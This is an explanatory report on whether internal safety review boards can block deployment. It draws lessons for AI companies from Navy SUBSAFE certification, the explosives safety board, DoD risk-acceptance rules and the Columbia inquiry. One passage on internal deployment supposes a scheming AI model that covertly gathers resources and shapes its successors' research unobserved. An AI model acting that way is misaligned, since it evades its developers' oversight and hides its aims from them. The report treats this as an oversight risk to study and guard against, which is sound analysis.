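# Giving internal AI safety review boards real authority to block deployment

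## What it takes for a review board to block a release

A safety review board is a group of specialists who examine a hazardous system before the organisation that built or bought it puts it to use. Armed forces have run such boards for decades, mostly for munitions, submarines and aircraft. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have set up their own more recently, to examine new models before staff or the public may use them. Some boards have blocking authority, the power to keep a system out of use until it meets their conditions. Others are advisory and give findings and recommendations to a decision-maker, who may decline them. Both kinds hold meetings, read test results and write reports, so they can be hard to tell apart until the board objects and somebody senior wants to go ahead anyway. An override is a decision to go ahead against the reviewers' finding, or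 without a review that the rules require.

### How a weapon reaches the field

*Safety in Systems Engineering Technical Review (SETR) Tutorial* (McKinlay, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) describes for safety engineers the five phases of an American weapon program. Officials first compare possible answers to a military need. Contractors then build prototypes and complete a preliminary design. In the third phase, engineering and manufacturing development, they finish the detailed design and test it. The fourth phase is production and deployment, and the fifth is years of operation and support. A senior official called the milestone decision authority must approve entry into the second, third and fourth phases. The factory first builds a limited batch for military testers to try, and full-rate production requires a further decision after those tests. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational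 use with ordinary units. The whole process takes 12 years on average, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, an audit that the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 3 December 2026, and the auditors consider that too slow.

The program manager, who must deliver the weapon on cost and on schedule, feels the delay most. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, the manager must also give credible reports on cost, schedule and performance to the milestone decision authority. The program manager works under a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs and is in turn under the head of acquisition for the whole service. Pressure for speed has grown lately. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (the Pentagon adopted that name in 2025) sets out a plan to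 reward program managers who take risks that turn out well. That is an awkward test for rare accidents, because a manager who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster will look successful 999 times out of 1,000.

Safety review runs alongside the engineering reviews. The US Navy's explosives safety board follows a typical schedule. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), it reviews a weapon before the preliminary and critical design reviews, around the developmental and operational tests, and again at limited production and deployment. Early reviews help because changing a drawing costs far less than changing a production line. The board is also more likely to get the change it wants, since if it first objects when the factory is running, it has to argue for a change despite the money already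 spent.

### How an AI model reaches its users

An AI model follows a roughly similar but much shorter path. A company trains the model on a large body of data, trains it further to behave as intended, and tests what it can do. Staff start using it, sometimes while testing continues. External deployment, the release of the model to customers or the public, happens later, though some models may never be released. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs before further training, use or release.

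*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and gives several reasons why this can be dangerous. The internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version later released to the public. Staff may also use it for AI research. If such a model were scheming, meaning that it covertly pursued goals its developers did not intend, it could gather resources and shape the research that produces its successors, and nobody outside the company would be in a position to notice. A company whose internal models sped up its own research could also gain a great deal of power unobserved.

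Stix and colleagues described these as threat scenarios in April 2025, and conceded that no public evidence showed whether companies were using internal models with little scrutiny. They also limited their argument to highly advanced general systems, because small specialised ones seldom pose severe risks. But one part of their argument applies even if no model schemes. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their most capable systems internal, perhaps for a system's whole working life, and a board that meets only before public release would never review those systems.

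The Department of Defense requires a signed acceptance of known hazards before they can endanger people, equipment or the environment. This rule covers developmental tests and demonstrations as well as fielding, so a test crew gets some of the protection that a combat unit gets. Internal deployment is an AI company's closest equivalent to the testing stage, though the comparison is loose because a missile test happens on a closed range, while a model in internal use may be writing the company's software.

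### Advice, signatures and vetoes

A reviewer can be independent and still have no power to stop anything. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering in defence programs, provides for independent technical risk assessments of every major program. Engineers carry these out before Milestones A and B, the decisions that open the second and third phases, and before production. Someone outside the program's chain of command must approve each assessment. But the assessments are only advisory, because the milestone decision authority has to "consider the results" and may then approve the program regardless.

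If a program requires a signature, it cannot proceed until a named person signs. Reviewers can therefore block it without objecting, and can wait for more evidence if they need it. Certification works this way. It is a signed statement, based on evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements and may operate. The best-known military example is the US Navy's submarine safety certification, which the Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963.

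If a release requires a signature, the power to block it depends on who signs. The US Army has long required a formal "materiel release", a finding that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable, before soldiers receive it. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the Army kept this requirement but gave the decision to its portfolio acquisition executives, the officials accountable for delivering the equipment. The argument for the move is that one official can weigh safety, schedule and upkeep together, and that the old process held up equipment without senior leaders knowing. The Army first ran a six-month pilot involving 26 programs, with a control group, and one participating drone program reached soldiers more than eight months sooner. But six months is too short to show whether rare accidents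 become more common.

When reviewers hold a veto, the program proceeds unless they act, so they must learn about the system in time, form a view and be willing to start a dispute. Many vetoes are also provisional, because a superior can overrule them. Such a veto is still worth more than advice if overruling it is difficult, for instance if the superior must sign by name, give written reasons and tell someone outside. If informal approval is enough to overrule it, it is worth about the same as advice. A program can also get around reviewers less visibly through a waiver, which is formal permission to skip or relax a requirement in a particular case. Whether OpenAI's safety committees hold a veto or only advise depends on their record as much as on their charters.

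### Who signs for a known hazard

Most hazards in a weapon program never lead to a confrontation of this kind. Engineers score each hazard, and the score determines which official may accept the risk. Risk acceptance is a named official's signed agreement to field a system that still has a known hazard. The scoring method comes from MIL-STD-882, whose current edition, E, dates from May 2012 and was amended in September 2023 (Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). The definitions and matrix below follow the 2012 text.

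Engineers first ask how bad the accident would be. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
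- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

They then estimate how likely the accident is, on a scale from Frequent to Improbable, with a sixth level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. The department offers the numerical bands in this table as examples for guidance. Programs without usable data rely on verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for Remote.

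| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

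The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction sets the rank of the official who must accept each level of risk. The head of acquisition for the service or for the Pentagon accepts High risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. (The Pentagon has since begun turning program executive officers into portfolio acquisition executives.) Before a High or Serious risk can be accepted, a representative of the command that will use the weapon must formally concur. This representative holds a position equivalent to the accepting official's and is the only party to the decision who speaks for the people in danger.

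No cell in the Department of Defense's risk matrix means "do not field". A High risk goes to a more senior official, who may accept it, and the department defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. The top severity category starts at one death and has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one mechanic gets the same severity score as one that kills a thousand people. This lack of distinction matters little when assessing a faulty hatch, but it would matter a good deal to an AI company that used the matrix.

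A hypothetical helicopter has a hydraulic weakness that could make it crash. A crash would kill the crew, so the severity is Catastrophic. Engineers estimate three crashes per million flight hours, which puts the probability in the Remote band. That combination makes the risk Serious, so an official at program executive officer level must sign before anyone flies with the weakness, and the users' representative must concur.

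Now suppose the program fits a warning sensor, and the engineers lower their estimate to six crashes per ten million flight hours. That is below one in a million, so the hazard is Improbable and the risk Medium. The program manager can now accept the risk, and the users' formal concurrence is no longer necessary. The risk is also no longer among the Serious and High risks that every fielding decision must address.

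These changes all followed from a fivefold drop in the estimated rate of fatal crashes. If the service flies 300 of these helicopters for 5,000 hours each, or 1.5 million hours in total, the expected number of fatal crashes falls from 4.5 to 0.9. The sensor is an improvement, but the program manager has still signed off on about one expected fatal crash.

The unit of exposure matters just as much. The Department of Defense lets programs measure exposure in flight hours, missile firings, miles, years or the life of one item, among other units. Over the 5,000-hour life of a single helicopter, the lower estimate amounts to a probability of 0.3 per cent, which is classed as Occasional. A Catastrophic hazard in that band is a High risk. The same helicopter with the same sensor therefore needs a signature from either the program manager or the service's head of acquisition, depending on the unit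 used.

The rules offer some protection against risk estimates chosen to suit the program. Programs must document their numerical definitions of probability, verify by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that a fix works, and have the risk accepted again if later accidents show it was higher than they thought. The scheme is also sensibly meant to spare senior people from deciding on minor hazards. But the engineer who leads the hazard assessment works for the program manager, and the result determines whether the program manager may sign off on the risk. The problem would be worse for a new AI model. A helicopter program can draw on flight hours and failure records, while an estimate of how often an unprecedented model might cause a catastrophe would rest largely on judgment, and a modest change in that judgment could allow a lower-ranking person to make the decision.

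### Five questions for any board

Five facts about a review board show its power better than its title does. They apply to a naval safety office as well as an AI company.

1. Is a positive signature required before fielding or release? If it is not, a late or understaffed review works in the program's favour.

2. Who can overrule the reviewers? It helps to know the person's rank, and more to know whether the same person answers for the schedule.

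3. Who appoints and pays the reviewers? This is the reporting line, the chain of people who decide a reviewer's budget, pay and promotion. It can change while the reviewer's formal powers stay the same. A technical authority is an engineering office outside the program that owns the technical requirements and alone may approve departures from them. The U.S. Department of War now plans to align the funding of such experts with portfolio acquisition executives and make them accountable to program leaders. Its stated reason is that too many of them, some without enough expertise, have caused delays and cost overruns.

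4. What lies outside the reviewers' remit? The independent technical risk assessments are compulsory only for major programs, so a smaller weapon can reach the field without one. For an AI company the obvious gap to look for is internal deployment.

5. Who outside the program learns of an override? The Department of Defense tells the organisations behind those assessments to keep their underlying analysis in case a congressional committee inquires. The committee has to know enough to ask.

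## US Navy submarine safety certification after the loss of Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the most likely sequence began when one or more pipe joints failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture probably froze in the air lines and blocked them, and the submarine became too heavy to rise.

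Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them by ultrasound, then a new technique, and 14 per cent fell below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard. But the yard tested on what Sullivan called a "not-to-delay vessel basis", so inspectors could look for bad joints only as long as the search did not delay the submarine.

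The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go. In June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), and on 20 December it issued the standard submarines had to meet to be certified. Existing submarines had to stay within limits on depth and manoeuvring until they passed an independent recertification, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the space shuttle disaster. The Navy amended the standard 37 times over the next 11 years, then turned it into a manual in 1974.

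### How a submarine gets its certificate

SUBSAFE aims to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the boat can recover if water gets in. Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, runs the program. Its engineers first draw a boundary around everything that matters to those aims, including the pressure hull, the pipes and valves that carry seawater, and the system that blows the ballast tanks. They record the boundary in a set of books for each class of submarine, so a shipyard worker can look up whether a particular valve falls inside it.

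For every job inside the boundary, the yard must keep what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. A NASA study of the program (2002) defines this as any statement of fact about quality that rests on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. Typical examples are weld forms, pressure-test results and records of where a metal came from. Workers sign for what they did, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or ..." If a yard fits a valve and then loses its pressure-test record, it must repeat the test or get formal permission to depart from the requirement, even if nobody thinks the valve is faulty.

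Auditors then check the evidence in two ways. In a certification audit, they examine one submarine when it leaves the builder or finishes a major overhaul. They sample work across the whole boundary and trace the full history of at least three critical components, checking who installed and inspected each part, whether those people had the right training, and where the metal came from. In a functional audit, they examine the yard itself, including its procedures and work in progress. Each firm authorised to work aboard submarines has a functional audit every two years, according to *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015).

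The yard must correct the more serious audit findings before the "fast cruise", a rehearsal in which the crew runs the submarine at the pier as if it were at sea. The program manager uses a checklist to assemble the evidence and presents it to a certifying official, who decides whether the boat may begin sea trials. The trials take the boat towards its design limits in small steps. A second review follows before the Navy authorises unrestricted operations.

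The certificate can also lapse. Anyone who opens up a system inside the boundary must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition, and the hull and recovery equipment need periodic inspections. If a submarine misses those inspections, the Navy can forbid it to submerge unless NAVSEA grants a waiver. NASA noted that maintenance periods of under six months do not require an audit by NAVSEA headquarters, and that the yard's own quality staff and the fleet check the work instead.

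### Who can stop it

The Navy calls its arrangement a "separation of powers". *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) depicts it as a certification authority surrounded by three offices. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule, and compliance with the safety rules. NAVSEA's engineering directorate is the technical authority. The safety and quality assurance office audits the work. All three must agree before the certifying official sees the evidence, and any of them can halt certification until the others have dealt with its concern.

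If a program manager thinks a weld is good enough and the engineers disagree, the manager can repair it, produce more evidence or ask the technical authority to approve a departure from the requirement. For a submarine already in service, the authority may agree on condition that the boat stays shallower or goes slower until a yard fixes the weld. NAVSEA rarely waives a SUBSAFE requirement for a new submarine, and both the technical authority and the safety office have to agree. Before signing, the certifying official must discuss and resolve any dissent and confirm that everyone agrees.

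The official who signs the certification is less independent than the engineers and auditors. The program executive officer, who supervises the program manager and is also responsible for delivering submarines, signs for a new submarine. The NAVSEA deputy commander in charge of submarines in service signs after a major overhaul. The protection therefore comes mainly from the two concurrences the official must obtain before signing.

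The safety office has also not been fully separate from the managers it audits. It answers through NAVSEA to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, while the managers building new submarines answer through the program executive officer to a civilian assistant secretary. But NASA found that in late 2002 one rear admiral held the top job on both sides, so he was responsible for buying new submarines and for the office that audited them. By February 2003 two admirals shared the work, but managers of submarines already in service still reported to the same deputy commander as the auditors.

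NASA nevertheless judged the safety office "relatively immune to budget pressures" because the Navy cannot use a submarine without the office's certificate, so cutting the auditors' budget would only delay the submarines. A committee of senior officers from several parts of NAVSEA oversees the program, and every waiver goes into the submarine's permanent records. But these checks are all internal, and Sullivan described no duty to tell Congress or anyone else outside the Navy about a waiver.

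### The record since 1963

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 20 more in the 61 years after the loss of Thresher. It has lost one, USS Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. NAVSEA (2024) confirmed that no certified submarine had ever been lost at sea.

SUBSAFE does not explain all of this difference. The earlier average includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and designs and crew training improved for other reasons as well. The independent safety office cannot explain the early success either, because the Navy did not set it up until September 1985. For the first 22 years, the program relied on its requirements, its records and a less independent system of audits.

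Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had deferred her safety work, and she was still operating without a certificate more than four years after the Navy issued the certification standard. She could do so because the Navy let older submarines operate under restrictions instead of keeping them in port until they qualified. That was a reasonable compromise given how many boats needed work, but there is less pressure to take a submarine out of service and finish the work when the fleet can still use it.

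It is much less clear that the deferral caused the crew's deaths. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. He was in charge of the program's technical requirements, which makes him an interested witness, and he did not say what the cause was. Scorpion is good evidence that a safety program can leave a submarine uncertified for years when the fleet needs it, but weak evidence of what certification would have prevented.

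The program also deteriorated during a period when no certified submarine sank, so the loss record alone would not have revealed the problem. NAVSEA ordered a full evaluation in 1984, and the new safety office's audits soon found discrepancies. After further incidents involving SUBSAFE components, the Navy's chief engineer appointed a senior group to review the whole program. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. The reviewers found that past success had encouraged complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements.

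### Boise and the cost of a lapsed certificate

The attack submarine USS Boise is the clearest example of the rule keeping a boat out of use. According to TWZ's *Navy calls it quits on attack submarine USS Boise's never ending overhaul*, the Navy planned to start her overhaul in 2013 but kept postponing it, mainly because no shipyard had room. She returned from her last voyage in January 2015, could not carry out normal operations by 2016, and lost her certification to dive in 2017.

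Boise moved to a private yard in Virginia in 2018, but her $1.2 billion overhaul began only in 2024, according to Military Times' *US Navy ends USS Boise submarine overhaul after price tag soars* (2026). The Navy ended the overhaul on 10 April 2026, explaining in *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (2026) that skilled workers could do more good building new submarines and maintaining the rest of the fleet. By then the Navy had spent almost $800 million on her and completed 22 per cent of the planned work, Navy Secretary John Phelan told Talcott (2026), in *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*. Phelan admitted that "we screwed up" and estimated that continuing could cost about $1.9 billion more. He doubted that she would be ready by 2029.

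The block on Boise held for nine years, while the Navy was short of submarines and NAVSEA could grant waivers. That is impressive, though Boise was also badly overdue for repairs, so a waiver would have sent a worn submarine to sea. Most of the expense came from the shortage of shipyard space, which affected boats across the fleet. Peck (2026), in *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*, reported that idle attack submarines and their crews had cost an estimated $3.4 billion over ten years. Certification added a date after which the Navy could no longer put off the overhaul and keep using the boat.

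The Navy is more flexible about other requirements. In August 2026 its director of submarine programs admitted taking a "calculated risk" with a new attack submarine, as Hill (2026) reported in *US Navy ditch SSN post-shakedown in 'calculated risk'*. The Navy had waived the yard period, separate from SUBSAFE certification, that normally follows a new boat's first months at sea.

### False and faulty records

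An auditor who checks paperwork can miss a bad part if its paperwork looks right. Schaffer, then deputy director of the Navy's submarine safety office, described three such failures.

The most serious problem was fraud by Bristol Alloys, a distributor of metal for critical submarine parts. The company altered genuine quality records to show different sizes or lengths, then used them to cover later orders. The fraud surfaced when someone assessing a single part asked both the distributor and the original mill for the same record, and the two copies did not match. Investigators then found widespread falsification. The government barred the company from further contracts, and its owner went to jail. When the shipbuilder physically inspected material that Bristol had already supplied, it found numerous substitutions. Engineers had to replace the material or work out whether it was safe to leave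 in place.

The second case resulted from a misunderstanding, not dishonesty. A 1987 military specification required suppliers to buy commercial-grade pipe and carry out certain extra tests. At first the commercial standard required nearly the same tests as the military one. Over the years, the body that wrote the commercial standard dropped some tests and made others optional, although the military specification still required them. Distributors thought they no longer had to do these tests and stopped, and Navy inspectors made the same mistake. Yards installed many shipments of inadequately tested pipe in critical places, and the Navy later had to assess each one.

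In the third case, a supplier changed how it melted a nickel-copper alloy, which left one end of each ingot with too little of the aluminium that gives the metal its strength. Nobody retrained the ingot trimmer to cut off more of the weak end. The test samples came from too far along the ingot to show the problem, and the manufacturer's unusually careful heat treatment made the weak metal look stronger than it would be after ordinary processing. The Navy needed hardness tests and statistical studies to gain reasonable assurance that the weakest metal had not reached critical parts.

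All three problems began with suppliers, which are not covered by the audits that authorised firms undergo every two years. The Navy relies on its purchasing process and a separate program of audits to control suppliers. The Bristol case also suggests that getting important records directly from whoever created them would be an inexpensive improvement, because even a more thorough audit of Bristol's copies might have found nothing wrong.

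### NASA's comparison and the Columbia inquiry

NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002 at the request of its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a former Secretary of the Navy. Its staff attended audits, visited shipyards, and published their first report that December. They found that NASA's program managers had much more freedom than the Navy's. A Navy program manager could not change a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from the engineers and auditors, while a NASA manager set a program's technical requirements and could negotiate changes to them. NASA's safety staff also had conflicting jobs, since they helped programs with their work and then had to check it independently.

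The NASA team suggested a separately funded organisation to verify compliance, but thought that copying the Navy's central technical authority might not be practical for NASA. Six weeks later, on 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program controlled its own schedule, budget, safety requirements and waivers. The program also provided most of the money for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused because nobody had shown that the damage was dangerous, which the engineers could not do without the pictures. SUBSAFE instead requires a submarine's builders to produce evidence that it is safe before it leaves port.

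The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, which NASA's team had thought impractical. The authority would have "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", in the words of a summary published by Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported. The board told NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again, and to report its progress to Congress every year.

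SUBSAFE was one of three models the board used. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies US Air Force rockets before launch. The board credited its work with a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, although the rockets and payloads were not necessarily comparable. The board chose all three organisations for their good records and did not look for organisations that had suffered disasters despite having equally independent engineers, so its evidence supports the recommendation but does not prove it.

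The third model, Naval Reactors, complicates the argument for a separate safety office. It runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion and had operated reactors for more than 5,400 reactor-years without an accident. NASA (2003) found that it had made safety so much a part of everyone's work that it did not need a safety office. A program manager still could not make critical decisions without the agreement of all the relevant technical managers. The director also serves for at least eight years, long enough to live with the consequences of a bad decision. A separate office may therefore matter less than requiring the person with the deadline to get other people's agreement.

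### Why the narrow scope matters

SUBSAFE can be strict partly because it covers so little. It certifies only that a defined set of parts meets written requirements for staying watertight and recovering from a flood, not that the submarine is safe in general or will succeed in its mission. Two engineers can usually agree on whether a weld has a valid test record, even if they disagree about how likely a flood is.

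This also avoids the bargaining over probability estimates that the Pentagon's risk-acceptance levels allow. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the submarine program's safety assessments do not rest on probabilities. The Navy used the ordinary risk-scoring standard for general hazards on new submarines, so both systems applied to the same boat.

The requirements also come from long experience. The specifications for each new class of submarine build on those of earlier classes, and for critical systems the Navy often tells contractors how to do the work as well as what result to achieve. That approach is harder to use with a new technology. When submarines began to use computers to control steering and diving, NAVSEA wrote a separate set of certification requirements, issued in 2004. An AI company reviewing a new kind of model has far less experience to rely on, and it would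 struggle to define as clearly which parts matter for safety.

SUBSAFE's narrow scope excludes serious dangers such as reactor accidents, fires and weapons, so a submarine with a perfect SUBSAFE record can still catch fire. Other organisations deal with these dangers, including the Navy's explosives safety board, which covers weapons.

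## The US Navy's explosives safety board

The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board grew out of two fires on aircraft carriers off Vietnam. On 26 October 1966, a magnesium flare ignited by accident aboard USS Oriskany, and a panicked sailor threw it back into the flare locker. The fire killed 44 men. On 29 July 1967, an electrical fault aboard USS Forrestal launched a Zuni rocket across a flight deck crowded with armed and fuelled aircraft. Soto, a Navy fuze engineer, attributes the launch partly to two teams that each bypassed a different safety device, thinking the other one would still work.

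The rocket started a fuel fire around the bombs. *H-008-6*, the Navy's official account (Cox, 2017), explains that firefighters expected to have about ten minutes before a bomb might explode. The first one exploded after 94 seconds and killed most of the trained firefighting team. In all, 134 men died.

According to Cox, these bombs were more than ten years old and in very poor condition, and had come aboard the day before because newer ones were scarce. The ship's ordnance officer called them an imminent danger and wanted them thrown overboard. That would have meant cancelling the day's mission, so the captain reluctantly accepted the risk. In *The USS FORRESTAL (CVA-59) fire and munition explosions*, Beauregard, a Navy explosives official who later wrote a history of Navy munitions, identifies the first bomb as a different model. He adds that the Navy had no data on how long any munition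 could survive a fuel fire.

According to *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004), Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey's investigators concluded that no crew could have put out the fire before the first major explosion with the equipment on board. Better firefighting would therefore not be enough unless the weapons also became safer. Until then, the manufacturer and the official buying the weapon had been mainly responsible for its safety.

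The Navy's own accounts give different years for the board's founding. Caro (2005), in *Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D*, gives 1967, but her office had given 1968 in another presentation six months earlier. Kratovil (1998), in *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program*, also gives 1968 and says the Forrestal investigation recommended the board. None of these accounts quotes a founding order, but 1968 is the better date because Kratovil, who headed the Navy's explosives safety office, dates the first meeting to 22 May 1968, when members reviewed the exploder of the Mark 48 torpedo.

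### Who sits on the board and what it reviews

The board's chair and secretariat come from the Navy's ordnance safety office, which is part of NAVSEA. Other members come from elsewhere in NAVSEA, its aviation counterpart NAVAIR, the Marine Corps, the fleet, the Naval Safety Center and the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations. Bomb disposal and health specialists also take part. Nobody may review a weapon they are responsible for designing, producing or using. But NAVSEA and NAVAIR include offices that buy weapons, so a reviewer can be independent of a program and still work for the same command.

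The board's authority comes mainly from two instructions. In OPNAVINST 8020.14, the Chief of Naval Operations orders NAVSEA to set up the board, and in NAVSEAINST 8020.6, NAVSEA sets the board's procedures. The Navy issued the current edition of OPNAVINST 8020.14 in July 2022, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. Caro also listed a 2005-era Secretary of the Navy instruction, SECNAVINST 5000.2C, that allows the Chief of Naval Operations to establish "system safety advisory boards".

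The board reviews new weapons and improvements to existing ones, including their software, fire controls and handling equipment. An accident can also trigger a review. This system might not have caught Forrestal's bombs, which were old stock brought back into use during a shortage.

A program office must request its own review and supply all the data. In the 1990s, the board held about 55 formal reviews a year. Kratovil describes a two-hour slot for each presentation, including questions, with a court reporter taking a transcript. Two hours is not much time to review a complicated missile. In the late 1980s the board began using specialist panels, and two now meet regularly, one on software and one on fuzes and ignition systems. The fuze panel receives documents 21 days ahead and may spend four to six hours on a design before its members confer privately.

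The fuze panel judges whether a design complies with each safety requirement, and its findings become final once the full board accepts them. The board then states whether it concurs with the weapon's design and makes recommendations. The program manager replies with the actions taken or planned. To close a panel finding, the program must submit a written justification or present one at a formal review.

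### Advice that a program cannot skip

A program needs an appropriate review by the board before it can begin shipboard or aircraft tests or get approval for production. But Kratovil also writes that the board has no authority "to impede the normal progress of a weapon acquisition", and does not intend to. It makes recommendations to the program manager and the milestone decision authority, so a program does not have to follow its advice.

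For example, a missile's fuze might lack a required safety feature. The fuze panel finds it non-compliant, and the board accepts the finding. The program can redesign the fuze, or get the risk accepted and go ahead with the fuze unchanged. The program does not need the board's signed approval to proceed, whereas a submarine cannot operate without its SUBSAFE certificate.

The officials who accept these risks are all on the acquisition side. In 1998 a program manager could accept even a serious risk. By 2005 that decision had moved up to the program executive officer, which reduced the program manager's freedom without giving the board more power.

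Kratovil writes that the Navy authorises production only after a program has "successfully completed" its reviews. A program can meet this requirement without removing every hazard, since accepted risks may remain. The requirement still gives the board some influence, because a program that arrives unprepared can lose time and the milestone decision authority can take a nonconcurrence seriously. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* describes the board's health members as making recommendations to the relevant systems commander or program executive.

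By October 2005 the Navy had added a flag-level review (a review by admirals). Caro's presentation includes it only as a line on an organisation chart and doesn't explain who took part or whether they could overrule the program. The review may have let the board take disputes to someone more senior than the program manager. But there is no public evidence that it changed the outcome of any dispute or took the power to accept risks away from acquisition officials.

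### Making munitions safer in a fire

After the Forrestal fire, the Navy tried insulating its bombs. The insulation eventually gave crews five to ten minutes before a 500-pound bomb in a fire exploded, but the explosion was just as violent. Insensitive munitions were a better solution. They are designed to react as mildly as possible to fire, bullets, fragments or the explosion of a weapon stored next to them.

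By 1975, Navy laboratories had developed plastic-bonded explosives that seemed likely to do this. In *NAVY formalizes a program to reduce the sensitivity of naval ordnance*, Beauregard recalls showing test results to the admiral in charge of air warfare, who asked when he could fill a carrier with weapons that used the new explosives. The Navy had not yet shown that it could make them in large quantities. Planners envisioned spending $20 million a year on the work, but it received only a little over $4 million a year from 1981 to 1984, according to *Navy issues an Operational Requirement (OR) for insensitive high explosives*.

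In May 1983 Admiral Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked for a progress report on the insensitive munitions program he remembered approving almost four years earlier. *The U.S. Navy's Insensitive Munitions program* reports that his staff found the Navy had no such program. Only a small research effort on explosives and gun propellants had survived. The offices that bought weapons had helped to shrink the program. They thought it interfered with their own responsibilities, and the Navy expected to fund it from existing budgets.

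Watkins's question led to the first thorough assessment of the Navy's munitions. Fifteen years after the safety board first met, Beauregard and his colleagues found that the Navy had lost some test data, and in many cases had never tested how a weapon reacted to heat, bullets or a nearby explosion. They ranked the 15 munitions most in need of a fix, with five-inch gun ammunition first because it was aboard the most ships, and general-purpose bombs second. The list also included the Harpoon and Tomahawk missiles, which the Navy had developed largely since the board began work.

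Staff presented the results to Watkins and his executive board on 29 March 1984. When one member asked where the money would come from, Watkins replied that buying two or three fewer aircraft would cover it, according to *CNO Executive Board (CEB) briefing on the sensitivity of Navy munitions*. That May he ordered that all new designs minimise the danger and set 1995 as the goal for replacing or improving the rest. Beauregard helped run the program and plainly wanted it to succeed, so his account is partisan. But the sequence of orders and budgets supports his main point that progress depended on a senior officer who could find the money.

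Weapon offices kept resisting. In October 1985 a team drawn partly from them argued that the Navy was more likely to lose a ship or a Marine battalion because it lacked the right weapons than because its explosives were slightly too sensitive. This is a serious argument, since delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. Beauregard thought the team had overlooked how much safer the new explosives were. In *Joint service Insensitive Munition policy*, he adds that several contractors had instructions to ignore Watkins's policy.

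In a 1991 study, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses estimated that insensitive munitions would have prevented 148 deaths, about two-thirds of the total, and $1.15 billion in damage in four carrier fires. They also warned that a less powerful explosive might force aircraft to fly more missions, and they had reservations about the price of the best replacement. Beauregard replies in *U.S. Navy Strike Warfare Office questions the Insensitive Munition policy* that the explosive costs a few hundred dollars in a weapon that may cost hundreds of thousands.

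By then the Navy had dropped the 1995 goal. *Navy goal of complete transition to Insensitive Munitions by 1995 revised* records that the new policy of June 1989 required changes to existing munitions only when they were technically, operationally and financially feasible. Nearly 50 years after the Forrestal fire, the Navy still told Congress in its 2018 budget request that "most Navy munitions react violently" to fire, shock and impact. The Navy had a reason to emphasise the problem because it was asking for money to fix it, but the statement was also an unflattering admission about its own weapons.

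### Waivers for munitions that fail the tests

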